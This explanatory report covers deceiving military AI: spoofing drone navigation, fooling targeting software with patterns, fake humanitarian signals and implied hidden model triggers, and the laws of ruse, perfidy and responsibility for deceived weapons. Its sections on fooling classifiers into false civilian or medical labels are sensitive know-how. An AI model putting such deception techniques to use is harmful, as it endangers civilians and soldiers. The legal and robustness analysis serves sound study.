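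Mignone simulated one 25 km drone flight over Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea, under complete cloud cover. The camera gave no position at any of the 44 checkpoints. The terrain profile gave a position at 31 and the magnetic map at 10, for a success rate of 93 percent with a median error of 21 m. At the other three, the drone relied on inertial data.

The result is weak evidence about real flights. Pratas is a low coral ring around a shallow lagoon, where terrain matching should do badly by Mignone's account. The simulator gave that method a preset success rate of about 78 percent, and its 31 successes out of 44 are close to that rate. The simulation also left out spoofing, though it does show how the cascade is supposed to degrade.

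Other navigation aids also have problems. Phone masts and television transmitters can serve as beacons, but an enemy can jam or bomb them. Star trackers work on spacecraft, but smaller ones that can detect stars by day are only now emerging. New satellites in low orbit would be as vulnerable as GPS to anti-satellite weapons. Mignone expects quantum sensors with much lower drift to take another five to ten years to reach small drones.

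Backup navigation, such as a camera and a map, does not protect a weapon from false satellite signals if the software ignores it. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russian weapons from Shaheds to Kinzhals have other means of navigation but default to satellites when a signal is available. This means they can also follow a counterfeit signal. A safer design would check the satellite reading against the terrain below.

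### Deceiving the camera and the map

Clouds, smoke and snow can block camera navigation by hiding the ground, much as jamming blocks satellite signals. Causing the system to calculate a false position is harder. At a height of 300 m, a camera with a 90-degree field of view captures a square of ground 600 m wide. A repainted roof of 20 by 20 m covers about 0.1 percent of the image, and the surrounding roads and fields will normally outweigh it when the image is matched to a map. At 30 m, the same roof fills 11 percent. To lead a high-flying drone off course, an adversary would have to alter a large part of the landscape consistently along the whole route.

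Camera navigation is easier to deceive over places that look alike. Rows of identical apartment blocks or rectangular fields can match the map at several points, and the software usually searches only near its current position estimate. If a spoofer has already moved that estimate by a kilometre, the software may match the camera image to the wrong apartment blocks and confirm the error. The map can also go out of date without any deception, because shelling destroys the buildings it shows.

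Research has concentrated on the matching software. In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) tested eight attacks on programs that recognise a place from a picture, including four designed for this task. They concluded that such a program has little defence by itself against a well-designed attack. A nearby robot is much easier to deceive with a printed pattern than a drone 300 m up, which would require a pattern as large as a building. An adversary facing camera navigation today would probably do better to wait for bad weather or hide the target from the detector that takes over at the end of the flight.

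## Civilian shielding: exploiting a system's restraint

Camouflage, decoys and false satellite signals all rely on an error in what a system perceives. An adversary can also stop a strike by a system that makes no such error, if the deployer has set it to spare civilians. Suppose a drone's software attacks only when two conditions hold:

$$\text{the target is military}\quad\text{and}\quad \hat{n}\le n^{*}$$

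Here $\hat{n}$ is the software's estimate of how many civilians the strike would endanger, and $n^{*}$ is the limit people have set for that kind of target. Real decisions are more complicated, because the law of war requires weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military value of the target and gives no fixed number. But the two conditions are enough to distinguish three acts that can stop the same strike.

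### Real civilians, disguised soldiers and imaginary crowds

An adversary can protect an ammunition truck by putting real civilians beside it, a tactic called human shielding. The software labels the truck and the people correctly, $\hat{n}$ rises above the limit and the drone holds its fire. The soldiers around the truck can instead dress as civilians. Each of them then fails the first condition as a target, and may also add to $\hat{n}$ for a strike on the truck. The adversary can also make the software report a crowd on an empty street. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal study of countermeasures against military AI, Kwik (2024) imagines a pattern that makes a system "hallucinate" dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound.

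The table assumes a limit of two civilians.

| Act | What the software reports | What is there | Who is in danger first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing civilians near the truck | A truck and 12 civilians | A truck and 12 civilians | The 12 civilians |
| Dressing soldiers as civilians | A truck and 12 civilians | A truck and 12 soldiers | The deployer's troops |
| Faking a crowd | A truck and 12 civilians | A truck | The deployer's troops |

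Kwik's first instinct is that using a fake crowd is not human shielding, because the ban is meant to keep civilians out of danger and the adversary has endangered none. Kwik compares it to spreading a rumour that dozens of civilians live in the empty rooms next to an arms depot, but accepts that one could reasonably argue the opposite.

Tricking software into reporting people who aren't there can still hurt civilians later. Suppose the deployer learns that about half the people its software reports on rooftops don't exist, and starts halving every count. The next time four real people are on a roof, the software counts them as two and attacks. Disguise also endangers civilians later. Forces News points out that once soldiers have hidden among civilians in a place like Pokrovsk, Ukrainian troops there can no longer safely tell non-combatants from the enemy, which makes life far more dangerous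 for real civilians.

### Shielding in recent wars

The firmest recent evidence of human shielding comes from the UN Secretary-General's annual report, *Children and armed conflict* (2026). UN staff verified that Israeli forces used two Palestinian children, a boy and a girl, as human shields during operations, one in the West Bank and one in the Gaza Strip. The UN warns that poor access keeps its figures well below the true scale, so two is a minimum.

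The same document lists nine verified military uses of schools and health facilities: four by Israeli forces, three by Hamas's armed wing and two by other Palestinian armed actors. These are weaker evidence of shielding, because soldiers may occupy a school for its walls or its view. Occupying it is shielding only if they intend the presence of civilians to deter an attack.

The UN human rights office's report *Human rights situation in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, including East Jerusalem* (2026) describes "serious concerns" over allegations that Palestinian armed groups deliberately placed military objectives among civilians to prevent attacks on those objectives. The report doesn't present the allegations as verified, and Israel had not answered the office's request for access to investigate.

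Ukraine's Security Service and the Donetsk regional prosecutor's office allege that Russian commanders ordered troops to use civilians as a human shield in an assault on the outskirts of Pokrovsk on 10 November 2025. Pohorilov (2025) reported the allegation eight days later in *Civilians exploited as human shields during Russian attack on Pokrovsk*. The allegation comes from one side's investigators and was made during the battle.

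None of these accounts describes shielding aimed at software. The Secretary-General warns that AI-supported target selection reduces human control, but doesn't connect this to the use of shields.

Civilian shielding also works only against an attacker who tries to avoid harming civilians. HRMMU's *Deadly drones* (2025), a bulletin from the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine, analyses 3,030 civilian casualties of short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Of these, 395 people died, and Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 89 percent of the casualties, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). The drones also hit clearly marked ambulances. Most such drones carry live cameras, so poor video is not a good general explanation for these strikes. The Institute for the Study of War cites a UN inquiry that concluded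 that Russia's drone attacks on civilians in southern Ukraine amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

Aid workers have also been attacked. Human Rights Watch's *Russian Forces Deliberately Attack UN Aid Convoy* (2025) reports that after drones attacked a UN aid convoy in October 2025, footage from one of them appeared within a day on a Telegram channel linked to the Russian military. OHCHR attributes to Israel the killing of 15 medical and humanitarian workers in Gaza on 23 March 2025. The presence of civilians gives a target little protection against forces that behave like this, so shielding is useful mainly against a comparatively careful opponent.

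### Civilian clothes under the drones

There are many more reports of soldiers wearing civilian clothes, in several cases because of drones. In January 2025 Ukraine's 28th Mechanized Brigade published aerial footage of alleged Russian soldiers in civilian dress in Toretsk, but the Kyiv Independent could not verify it. In Militarnyi's *Russian Troops Use "Goat" Tactic*, a Ukrainian airborne corps says that Russian troops disguise themselves to escape drones and artillery, and that some female soldiers pose as residents and carry ammunition and radio batteries in plastic bags. A reporter for the German newspaper Bild also published video of Russian soldiers in black sportswear near Pokrovsk.

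In April 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence published an intercepted conversation and said that soldiers of a Russian air assault division near Orikhiv were dressing as civilians to avoid strikes from the air (UNITED24 Media's *Russian Troops Employ New Tactics Involving Civilian Disguises on Orikhiv Front*, 2026). In June, 24 Канал reported that Russian soldiers in occupied Donetsk were doing the same.

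Ukrainian soldiers say that Russian troops' civilian disguise works, at least for a while. A drone commander with the call sign Liutyi says in Espreso's *Russian troops in civilian clothes targeting Ukrainian positions in Pokrovsk* (2025) that it complicates targeting, "as we cannot engage actual civilians". He adds in the Kyiv Independent's *Russian soldiers fighting disguised as civilians in Pokrovsk, Ukraine's military says* (2025) that Ukrainian troops sometimes identify the enemy only once the shooting starts. A reconnaissance officer interviewed for Deutsche Welle's *Ukraine* (Nynko and Sokolova-Stekh, 2025) also found it very difficult to tell Russian soldiers from civilians.

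Russian soldiers make the same accusation. One said that Ukrainian troops in Sloviansk pose as civilians and travel in civilian cars (Lenta.ru's *Российский боец рассказал о способах маскировки солдат ВСУ в Славянске*, 2026). A day later, a Russian artillery officer said that Ukrainian soldiers near Lyman were cycling in shorts to fetch petrol, food and water (RT's *Солдаты ВСУ маскируются под гражданских и ездят на велосипедах за провизией*, 2026).

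Each side gains from accusing the other of a war crime. The Ukrainian accusations are better supported because they come from several units over about 17 months and include interviews with foreign reporters. Each Russian accusation comes from a single soldier speaking to a pro-government outlet. Nobody has published a count, so it is unclear how common the practice is on either side.

The accusations can themselves endanger civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Drones to Target Civilians in Alarming Development* (2025) describes a video of a drone attack on a civilian woman, with a caption saying that Ukrainian soldiers ride bicycles and that "this character was accurately eliminated". RT published its story about cycling soldiers a year later, and drone pilots could use it as the same excuse, whether or not it is true. People who have fled the front line told the United Nations in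 Ukraine (2026) that they felt hunted while shopping, walking their dogs or cycling.

In all these cases, the disguised soldiers were apparently trying to deceive people, either drone pilots or troops on the ground. None of the reports shows a disguise aimed at software, which is unsurprising while pilots still choose most targets. The same tracksuit might well work on a detector that had learned to recognise soldiers by their uniforms. The closest real case of people exploiting software's restraint is still the placing of a traffic cone on a robotaxi's hood.

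### The compliance paradox

*AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (White, Kwik and Velenczei, 2026), an article for West Point's Lieber Institute, describes a hypothetical convoy on a contested road. The vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian codes, move like an evacuation convoy and have digital signatures that match a register of protected vehicles. A surveillance system classifies the convoy as medical, so the weapons-control system holds its fire. Minutes later, the uncrewed vehicles release armed drones that kill some of the defenders.

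The article warns of a "compliance paradox": the more faithfully an army designs its systems to respect protected status, the more an opponent can gain by faking that status. The argument runs as follows:

1. A lawful system must hold fire when it recognises protected persons.
2. An adversary can predict a rule that the system follows reliably.
3. The adversary can produce the conditions that trigger the rule.
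4. So better compliance can create a new weakness.

The first premise is sound for a medical convoy but too strong for civilians near a legitimate target. In their case the law forbids the attack only if the expected harm is excessive. Two civilians might be enough to stop a strike on a lone truck but not one on a missile launcher. An adversary who relies on human shields therefore has an incentive to use more of them for more valuable targets. The premise also assumes that the system can recognise what is protected. An adversary can't exploit this restraint in software that can't recognise a red cross, but such software may fire on real ambulances.

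An adversary can predict a system's restraint most easily when an emblem triggers it. A red cross protects people only if everyone knows what it means, so the adversary doesn't have to discover the trigger. The limit $n^{*}$ is harder to learn because the deployer can keep it secret, and the absence of a strike reveals little, since the drone might have failed to detect the truck or run out of battery. White and colleagues argue that an adversary can map and probe any system that applies its rules consistently. A deployer can't lawfully counter this by firing on ambulances at random, but it can vary which marked convoys it inspects.

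Whether the third premise holds depends on the act. Civilian clothes cost almost nothing, but an adversary who invents a convoy has to fake its codes, movements and register entry all at once. A false crowd is probably the hardest to produce. Kwik notes that an adversary who only wants soldiers to go undetected can accept any wrong label, while one who wants the system to detect imaginary civilians needs it to produce the label "civilian". The optimised patterns in earlier sections lost much of their effect on real objects and unfamiliar software, even when any error counted as success.

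Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion holds only if the sensors record no difference between a real ambulance and a fake, which is the same condition that makes a decoy unbeatable. Let $a$ be the share of real ambulances that the software recognises and $b$ the share of fake ones that it accepts. Compliance requires a high $a$, while the weakness comes from a high $b$. Under that condition $a$ cannot rise without $b$, but a register that is hard to forge could raise $a$ and lower $b$. The paradox is therefore a serious problem mainly for signals that anyone can copy.

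Human soldiers face the same exploitation, as Liutyi's complaint shows, but White and colleagues argue that software makes the problem larger, because an adversary who finds a trick that works on one system can use it across the battlefield. This seems right, since a soldier who falls for a disguise can warn the rest of the unit that evening, whereas a thousand drones with the same software will repeat the mistake until someone updates them. White and colleagues also suggest that an adversary might broadcast a signal that looks like random noise but leads the software to report a medical convoy. No person would notice such a signal. White and colleagues give no case of anyone using one in war.

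They also consider the opposite view, that machines are harder to exploit because they feel neither fear nor pity, but answer that the weakness comes from following rules, which requires no emotions. A system without anger still has some advantage. Soldiers who have just lost friends to a man in a tracksuit may shoot the next man in a tracksuit, and software won't do that unless someone changes its settings.

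The system can also wait, look again or refer the decision to a person before it either attacks or lets the convoy pass. If the defenders detect the convoy 20 km away, and it drives at 60 km/h and must come within 5 km to release its drones, they have 15 minutes. A second look can show that a roof is empty, but it may not expose a disguise. UNITED24 Media reports that in December 2025, men in civilian clothes watched Ukrainian positions near Huliaipole for some time before a radio they were carrying switched on and gave them away. If the convoy has real human shields, a second look only confirms that they are there, and waiting helps only if they leave.

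### A hundred marked convoys

Suppose a hundred convoys with medical markings approach a defended line over several months. In one scenario, 5 of them are counterfeits carrying weapons, and in the other, 50 are. Each real convoy carries ten patients, and an attack on it would kill or injure them all.

The deployer has four possible policies. It can honour every marking, or it can ignore the markings and attack every convoy. It can also send a drone for a second look and attack the convoys that seem false. Suppose this identifies 80 percent of the counterfeits but also leads to attacks on 2 percent of the real convoys. Finally, it can have soldiers stop and search every convoy. Suppose this finds all the counterfeits but delays the real convoys, and 1 percent of their patients die as a result.

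| Policy | Patients harmed, 5 counterfeits | Counterfeits that get through | Patients harmed, 50 counterfeits | Counterfeits that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour every marking | 0 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Second look, then attack | 19 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop and search | about 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Ignore markings | 950 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Ignoring the markings harms 190 patients for every attack it prevents when 5 of the 100 convoys are counterfeit, and 10 when 50 are. A commander who has lost soldiers to such attacks will find the second ratio much easier to accept, so a rise in counterfeits puts real patients at risk. But the patients in the real convoys are as harmless as before. The total harmed falls from 950 to 500 only because the example keeps the number of convoys at 100. If the adversary adds 45 counterfeits and the 95 real convoys keep driving, ignoring the markings still harms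 950 patients.

When counterfeits are rare, a larger share of the convoys attacked after the second look are genuine. With 5 counterfeits, the deployer attacks about 6 convoys, 2 of them genuine, while with 50 it attacks 41, only 1 of them genuine. As with the tank detector, even a low error rate matters when most of the objects being checked are harmless.

Stopping and searching vehicles harms fewer patients than a second look, but it exposes the soldiers at the roadside to whatever is inside. It also requires control of the road, and a drone 20 km beyond the front line can't search a vehicle.

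Ignoring the markings would also weaken the case for ignoring them. Once a red cross protected nobody, the adversary would have no reason to paint one on a weapons carrier, so almost every marked convoy that the drones attacked would be real. The danger would shift from the deployer's soldiers to the sick and wounded. Medical crews would cover their markings or stop driving, and patients would die at home without appearing in any count of strike deaths.

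White and colleagues fear this outcome, arguing that without a legal ban on such counterfeits, states would have a powerful incentive to degrade or disregard protective signals in automated systems. The next section discusses whether the law bans them. Even a clear ban might not be enough, since hospitals have some of the strongest legal protection in war and are still attacked every day, on a range of pretexts, according to the ICRC's *Attacks on the medical mission* (2026). Suspicion that an ambulance is counterfeit would give attackers another pretext.

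### Can targeting software recognise a red cross?

The first policy in the table requires software that detects the marking. In Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (2026), Michael Loftus writes that the US Department of Defense does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. He infers that protective emblems are missing from the training data or that the models treat them as background. Armed forces rarely publish such data, so his inference is hard to check.

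Aid workers may need the recognition more than most civilians because they can resemble soldiers. They travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds, use radios heavily and talk regularly to armed groups. Many carry their own organisation's logo, which has no special status under the Geneva Conventions and would have to be learned separately by a model.

Two of Loftus's examples are less convincing as evidence about software. In Kabul in August 2021, an American drone strike killed ten people, including an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into a car. In southern Lebanon in November 2023, an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and three granddaughters after the family had loaded water into their car. Loftus suggests that algorithms designed to detect car bombs may have flagged both cars, but concedes that outsiders cannot know how the targets were selected.

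Loftus mainly proposes a pass/fail test that software would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. Commanders would also have to confirm that a system can handle the aid organisations in their area, and the ICRC would help set standards for training data. The test would make the trigger of the compliance paradox an official requirement. Loftus accepts that some will misuse emblems or poison the training data, but replies that an enemy's crime doesn't end the duty to protect civilians. The convoy example supports the proposal, at least while counterfeits are rare. If software can't recognise an emblem, the bottom row of the table applies to any ambulance it mistakes for a military vehicle.

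The test's value would depend heavily on the pictures used. With the camera from the decoy example, a red cross 1 m wide is only one pixel wide when the drone locks on from 1 km away, and it reaches ten pixels only in the last few seconds. Software could therefore pass every test on close-up photographs and still lock on to an ambulance. An electronic emblem could be detected from farther away, and Loftus notes that the ICRC is exploring a new kind of emblem for autonomous weapons, though the existing proposals are technically demanding. An adversary could also capture a transmitter along with the ambulance carrying it.

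A better test would check what the software does after it recognises the emblem. If it drops the convoy from its list of targets, a fake convoy can drive on unobserved. If it withholds the strike, keeps watching the convoy and alerts a person, real patients are just as safe and a fake convoy gains much less.

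## Ruse, perfidy or attack: who answers for a deceived weapon

The law of war permits most deception. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The treaty predates software that recognises targets, so lawyers disagree about what some of these rules mean when the adversary deceives a machine instead of a soldier.

### Ruses, perfidy and attacks

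Article 37 allows ruses and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law of war entitles them to protection, or obliges them to give it, with the intention of betraying that belief. The classic case is soldiers who wave a white flag and then shoot the troops who come to accept their surrender. Pretending to be wounded or a civilian can also be perfidy.

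*Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015) points out that the rule against perfidy applies only if the deception leads to death, injury or capture, so an army that uses the same trick to destroy an empty car does not break it. A separate rule bans the improper use of the red cross and other protected emblems even if nobody is harmed, but it covers only recognised emblems, signs and signals. A soldier who wears a false armband of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to scout a prison camp breaks this second rule, but one who gets in by merely claiming to work for the ICRC does not.

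Under Article 49, any act of violence against the adversary is an attack, even in defence. The attacker has the heaviest duties. It must do everything feasible to check that the target is military and to reduce harm to civilians, and must not strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Both sides also have lighter duties in all their military operations. Under Article 57(1) they must take constant care to spare civilians, and under Article 58 they must, as far as feasible, protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. But Kwik notes that a side that is not attacking does not have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

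The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, and they dispute which kinds of harm the ban on perfidy covers. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing or wounding "treacherously" and do not mention capture. Price, a US Marine Corps lawyer, notes in *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (2020) that the United States does not include capture in the ban either. Soldiers who feigned injury only to take prisoners would therefore break Article 37, but not the rule as the United States interprets it.

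States also disagree about which operations are violent enough to be attacks. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a case study from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, reports that Denmark, Israel and Peru treat a cyber operation as an attack only if it causes physical damage. France, Germany, Japan and several others also include operations that disable a target without physically damaging it. If states applied the same views to sensors, France might treat a signal that disabled a drone's detector without damaging it as an attack, while Denmark might not.

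### Five aims of a deceiver

A hacker who takes over a drone and fires its weapons is clearly the attacker, but an adversary who only changes what the drone's sensors receive has much less control. Kwik fears that in the second case each side will call the other the attacker and neither will take the precautions that protect civilians. His 2024 article therefore classifies deceptions by what the adversary wants and foresees.

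| Aim | Example | Is the adversary an attacker, according to Kwik? |
|---|---|---|
| False positives against the deployer's forces | A drone takes its own side's tanks for enemy tanks | Yes |
| False positives against civilians | A sentry gun takes villagers for soldiers | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
| False positives against anything at all | A drone wastes its munitions on buses or trees | Yes, if harm to people or property is foreseeable |
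| False negatives | A tank's software fails to detect soldiers | Usually not |
| General loss of accuracy | Any error will do | Only if violent harm is foreseeable enough |

An adversary who tricks a drone into bombing its deployer's own fuel depot has all the duties of an attacker, including checking whether the explosion would kill too many people in nearby houses.

Kwik's shorter *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024) uses a fictional massacre to illustrate false positives against civilians. A vendor in an occupied town hands out turtle figurines at the market. Like the real printed turtle described earlier, the figurines have a shell pattern that software mistakes for a rifle, and the occupier's sentry guns kill dozens of people on their way home. Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles was itself an attack, which the occupier's adversary carried out through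 the occupier's guns.

Some adversaries want a weapon to miss its target and do not care what it hits instead. Kwik's historical example is the false intelligence Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to protect the real targets rather than to have homes bombed. In Kwik's view, indifference does not excuse the deceiver if the harm is foreseeable.

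The classification is less clear when an adversary only wants to make a system unreliable, so that the deployer loses faith in it and withdraws it. Kwik would rarely call corrupting training data an attack, because the adversary cannot know where or when the deployer will use the finished model. Civilian deaths are much easier to foresee if the adversary makes a convoy's automatic guns less accurate in towns.

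Hiding soldiers from a weapon makes the weapon less violent. Some lawyers might still call this deception an attack if it seriously harmed the deployer's military capacity, but the label would matter little in practice because it puts few civilians at extra risk.

### Foreseen harm and intended harm

The Oslo Manual, a non-binding text that a group of legal experts published in 2020, relies more on intent. As Kwik summarises it, adversaries who interfere with a weapon become responsible for its strikes if they knowingly direct it at a target or kind of target they have chosen, or if they intend it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If they only foresee that their interference will make the strikes indiscriminate, the deployer remains the attacker, though the adversary may still have failed to take constant care.

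William Boothby, one of the main contributors to the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the diversion of a missile to a parry. A swordsman who knocks a blade aside changes where it goes without adopting it as a weapon. In Boothby's view, an adversary who turns a missile away from its target likewise does not take on the attacker's duties, because the adversary is not choosing a new target.

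Suppose a raiding party hides its truck in a town that the deployer controls and puts up patterns that make the deployer's drones mistake parked cars for military vehicles. The raiders only want to save the truck and its two soldiers, but they expect the drones to kill about four civilians. Under the Oslo Manual, the deployer is the attacker, and Boothby could call the trick a parry. Kwik would treat the raiders as attackers, so they would have to consider whether four deaths were excessive to save one truck. If the raiders expected the drones to kill large numbers of civilians in a crowded street, the approaches would lead to largely the same result, because Kwik considers that creating such an obvious danger would breach even the lighter duties.

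Kwik goes further than the Oslo Manual on the grounds that the deployer often cannot perceive an optimised pattern, so only the adversary can take precautions. This argument is persuasive for patterns that people cannot see, but weaker for a wooden tank, which the deployer could have recognised as a decoy by looking again.

Both approaches depend on what a commander knew or wanted, which is hard to prove. Kwik suggests inferring this from the technique used to deceive the weapon. If an adversary has trained a hidden trigger into a model and can choose exactly when and how the weapon errs, the adversary almost certainly wanted the result. The deployer may be the only side able to find evidence of the technique, because it holds the weapon's records.

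### Can a machine be the victim of perfidy?

The second edition of the Tallinn Manual (2017) records a disagreement among its experts over whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy. In their example, an adversary kills an enemy by sending the enemy's pacemaker malware disguised as a legitimate message, which deceives the device but not its owner. The majority considered this perfidy, but a minority argued that perfidy requires betraying the confidence of a human being.

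Price defends the minority view, mainly on the wording of the law. Article 37 refers to an adversary who believes something, and computers have no beliefs. The rules for US military commissions and the International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes both require the deception of "one or more persons". Price also argues that the ban on perfidy is meant to preserve enough trust between enemies for them to accept a surrender or negotiate a peace, and that a soldier's trust in software helps with neither. Armies may lawfully use each other's passwords because each army is responsible for guarding its own, and Price would treat military computers the same way.

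Price finds perfidy if a pacemaker's owner has to tap a button to accept a fatal false update, but not if the device accepts it automatically. The owner dies the same way in both cases, and Price concedes that the distinction looks arbitrary, but argues that the offence lies in deceiving people, since soldiers are lawful targets anyway.

In a 2024 article, Kwik also preferred the human-only view, arguing that a machine just executes its programming. Velenczei's *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025) concluded that the chance of a machine being deceived in the legal sense was "highly limited, if not impossible" under current understandings, but noted an emerging debate about whether the law should change.

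By June 2026 both had changed position. In their Lieber Institute article with White, they argue that existing law already covers a deceived machine. Their test is whether a false sign of protection makes a weapon hold its fire as the law requires, and whether the deceiver then exploits this to kill or injure people. A weapon that holds fire for a false ambulance relies on the sign as much as a soldier would. They think the compliance paradox described in the previous section makes a legal ban all the more necessary.

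This seems the better reading of the rule's purpose, and one of Price's own arguments supports it. Price explains that flags and emblems, unlike passwords, cannot work if armies conceal them or keep changing them. The same is true of a radio code that identifies an ambulance to every weapon in the area. But the human-only view is stronger in a criminal trial. The Court's Elements of Crimes refer to persons, and its statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly. It would therefore be easier to hold a state responsible for deceiving a machine than to convict the officer who ordered it.

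Price would rather extend the ban on misusing emblems to images that only a machine would classify as an emblem. That would protect the red cross, but not civilians, who have no emblem.

In many cases the dispute makes no difference, because a person has been deceived on any view. An officer who reads "medical" on a screen and cancels a strike is one example. The Tallinn experts agreed that the person deceived need not be the person killed. The disagreement is about weapons that classify a target and decide whether to fire without a person in between.

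### Four cases

The stripes on Russian army trucks are camouflage, which Article 37 names as a ruse. Henderson and colleagues add that armies don't have to mark land vehicles at all, as long as they don't use false markings. Under Kwik's classification, the stripes are meant to cause a false negative, so painting them is not an attack. But suppose the detector happens to label a striped truck as an ambulance. The crew cannot see the label and knows only that drones don't attack the truck. Kwik leaves open how much this ignorance should matter, but if the crew did know, an intention to abuse legal protection would be much easier to prove. If the crew recovered a drone, discovered the label and then exploited the mislabelling to get close enough to kill the drone's operators, the claim that the paint was camouflage would be much less convincing.

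In the second case, the adversary deliberately covers a lorry in a pattern that makes the weapon label it "medical", although people see no red cross. It is uncertain whether this misuses the emblem. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether even a false email address ending in "icrc.org" does so. Whether the deception is forbidden perfidy depends on what the lorry is used for. If it only delivers food, the deception has not led to anyone's death or capture, so Article 37 does not ban it. If soldiers jump out and kill the deployer's troops, White and colleagues would find perfidy, while Price would find it only if the label had deceived a person.

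An adversary can also make a drone's software falsely report civilians on the roof of a military building. This is not an attack either, because its effect is to prevent a strike. Kwik doubts that it is human shielding, as the previous section explained. It could still be perfidy, since it leads the deployer to believe that the law protects the people on the roof. Whether it is forbidden again depends on the result. Henderson and colleagues consider a similar case, in which an adversary alters the enemy's targeting database so that a headquarters appears as a hospital. They regard this as forbidden perfidy only if the headquarters is directly involved in operations to kill, injure or capture the enemy. By the same reasoning, inventing civilians is more serious when the building is an artillery command post than when it stores blankets.

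The hardest case is a missile diverted into a village, where the answer depends on which side controls the village. Suppose Russia fires a missile at a military target near Kyiv, and Ukraine's Lima system feeds it a false position, so that it lands in a Ukrainian village and kills five people. CCDCOE analyses a similar case in which the defender hacks the missile instead. The launch is still an attack by the side that fired, but the diversion is not an attack, because the defender controls the village and the act is not directed "against the adversary". Even a defender who deliberately steered the missile into its own civilians to blame the enemy would not be attacking them under Article 49, though it would violate their right to life under human rights law.

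This limits Kwik's solution. Adversaries mostly use decoys and false signals on territory they hold, so the civilians at risk are usually their own. If CCDCOE is right, foreseeable harm to these civilians does not make the adversary an attacker, and only the lighter duties and human rights law protect them. How those duties apply to Ukraine depends on whether it could predict that the diversion would put its civilians in more danger. If the missile would otherwise have killed ten people, and a diverted missile has a one-in-twenty chance of killing five, spoofing cuts the expected deaths from ten to 0.25. If the missile was heading for an empty depot, the same diversion adds risk, and Ukraine would need a good reason for it.

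Sending the missile back into a Russian village would be different. CCDCOE and van Benthem (2021), in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces*, agree that returning a missile to the enemy is a new attack. The defender cannot justify an unlawful attack by citing its duty to protect its own people, because that duty requires only feasible measures, and an unlawful attack does not count as one. Drones that Ukraine diverts towards Russia therefore raise harder legal questions than those that come down in Ukraine, although a spoofer with little control over where they come down is less likely to have chosen a target.

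Neither answer fits a Ukrainian drone that crashes in Latvia after Russian signals send it there. Latvians are neither Russia's adversary in this war nor under its control. Responsibility would depend largely on other law, such as the duty to respect a neighbour's territory, and on proof that the signals caused the crash.

### Why the deployer keeps its duties

Under Article 51(8), one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. If an adversary puts a weapons store under a hospital, the deployer still may not kill an excessive number of patients and blame the adversary for the excess deaths. The protection belongs to the patients, who have broken no rule. Without Article 51(8), a government could strip its own people of protection by breaking the law, and an enemy could strip them of it by accusing the government of doing so. Both sides readily make such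 accusations, as the claims about soldiers in civilian clothes show.

The deceiver and the deployer can therefore both be responsible for a deceived weapon. Even when Kwik treats the deceiver as the attacker, the deployer must keep monitoring its weapons and intervene if they endanger civilians. A deployer that releases weapons with badly corrupted software could also be launching indiscriminate attacks. CCDCOE suggests that the duty to take feasible precautions may include securing a missile's controls against intruders, although it concedes states have not explicitly accepted this.

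Commanders face the greatest demands when they use weapons that select their own targets. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that a commander must assess in advance every strike such a weapon might make, wherever and whenever it is active and "whoever or whatever" triggers the strike. On that reading, the commander must also consider that an adversary's pattern could trigger a strike. Kwik asks less of the deployer, holding it responsible only for deceptions it could foresee and identify.

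The difference shrinks with experience. The occupier in the turtle story could hardly have expected the first massacre, since its guns had never mistaken the villagers for soldiers before. It withdrew all the guns afterwards. If it had learned about the turtles and switched the guns back on without fixing the problem, it could no longer have claimed that further deaths were unforeseeable.

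## What robustness research can and cannot defend

A deployer that expects painted trucks and dummy tanks will want a detector that is harder to deceive. Researchers have worked on this for more than a decade. They usually call a model robust if it keeps giving the right answer when an opponent alters its input in permitted ways. How useful that robustness is depends on which alterations they permit, and the usual choice has little to do with what soldiers can do to a truck.

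### The set of allowed changes

In the most common test, the opponent may change every pixel of a picture $x$, but each one only by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The set of allowed changes is

$$B_\varepsilon(x)=\{x' : |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon \ \text{for every pixel } i\}$$

A model is robust at $x$ if it gives the right answer for every picture in this set. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, and researchers often set $\varepsilon$ to 8. A dark green bonnet with a brightness of 60 may then vary between 52 and 68. Covering the bonnet with a sand-coloured tarpaulin with a brightness of 170 changes those pixels by 110, almost 14 times the limit. A model can therefore be robust in this sense and still miss the truck once its crew has covered the bonnet.

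Raising the limit doesn't help. At a limit of 128, the opponent can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so a model that gives the same answer throughout the set must give that answer to every picture. A useful set would include tarpaulins and exclude grey rectangles, but such a set is much harder to write as a formula.

An inflatable tank is also outside the test because the detector identifies it as a tank before any pixels are changed. If the detector's output is stable under small changes, it will keep identifying the decoy as a tank.

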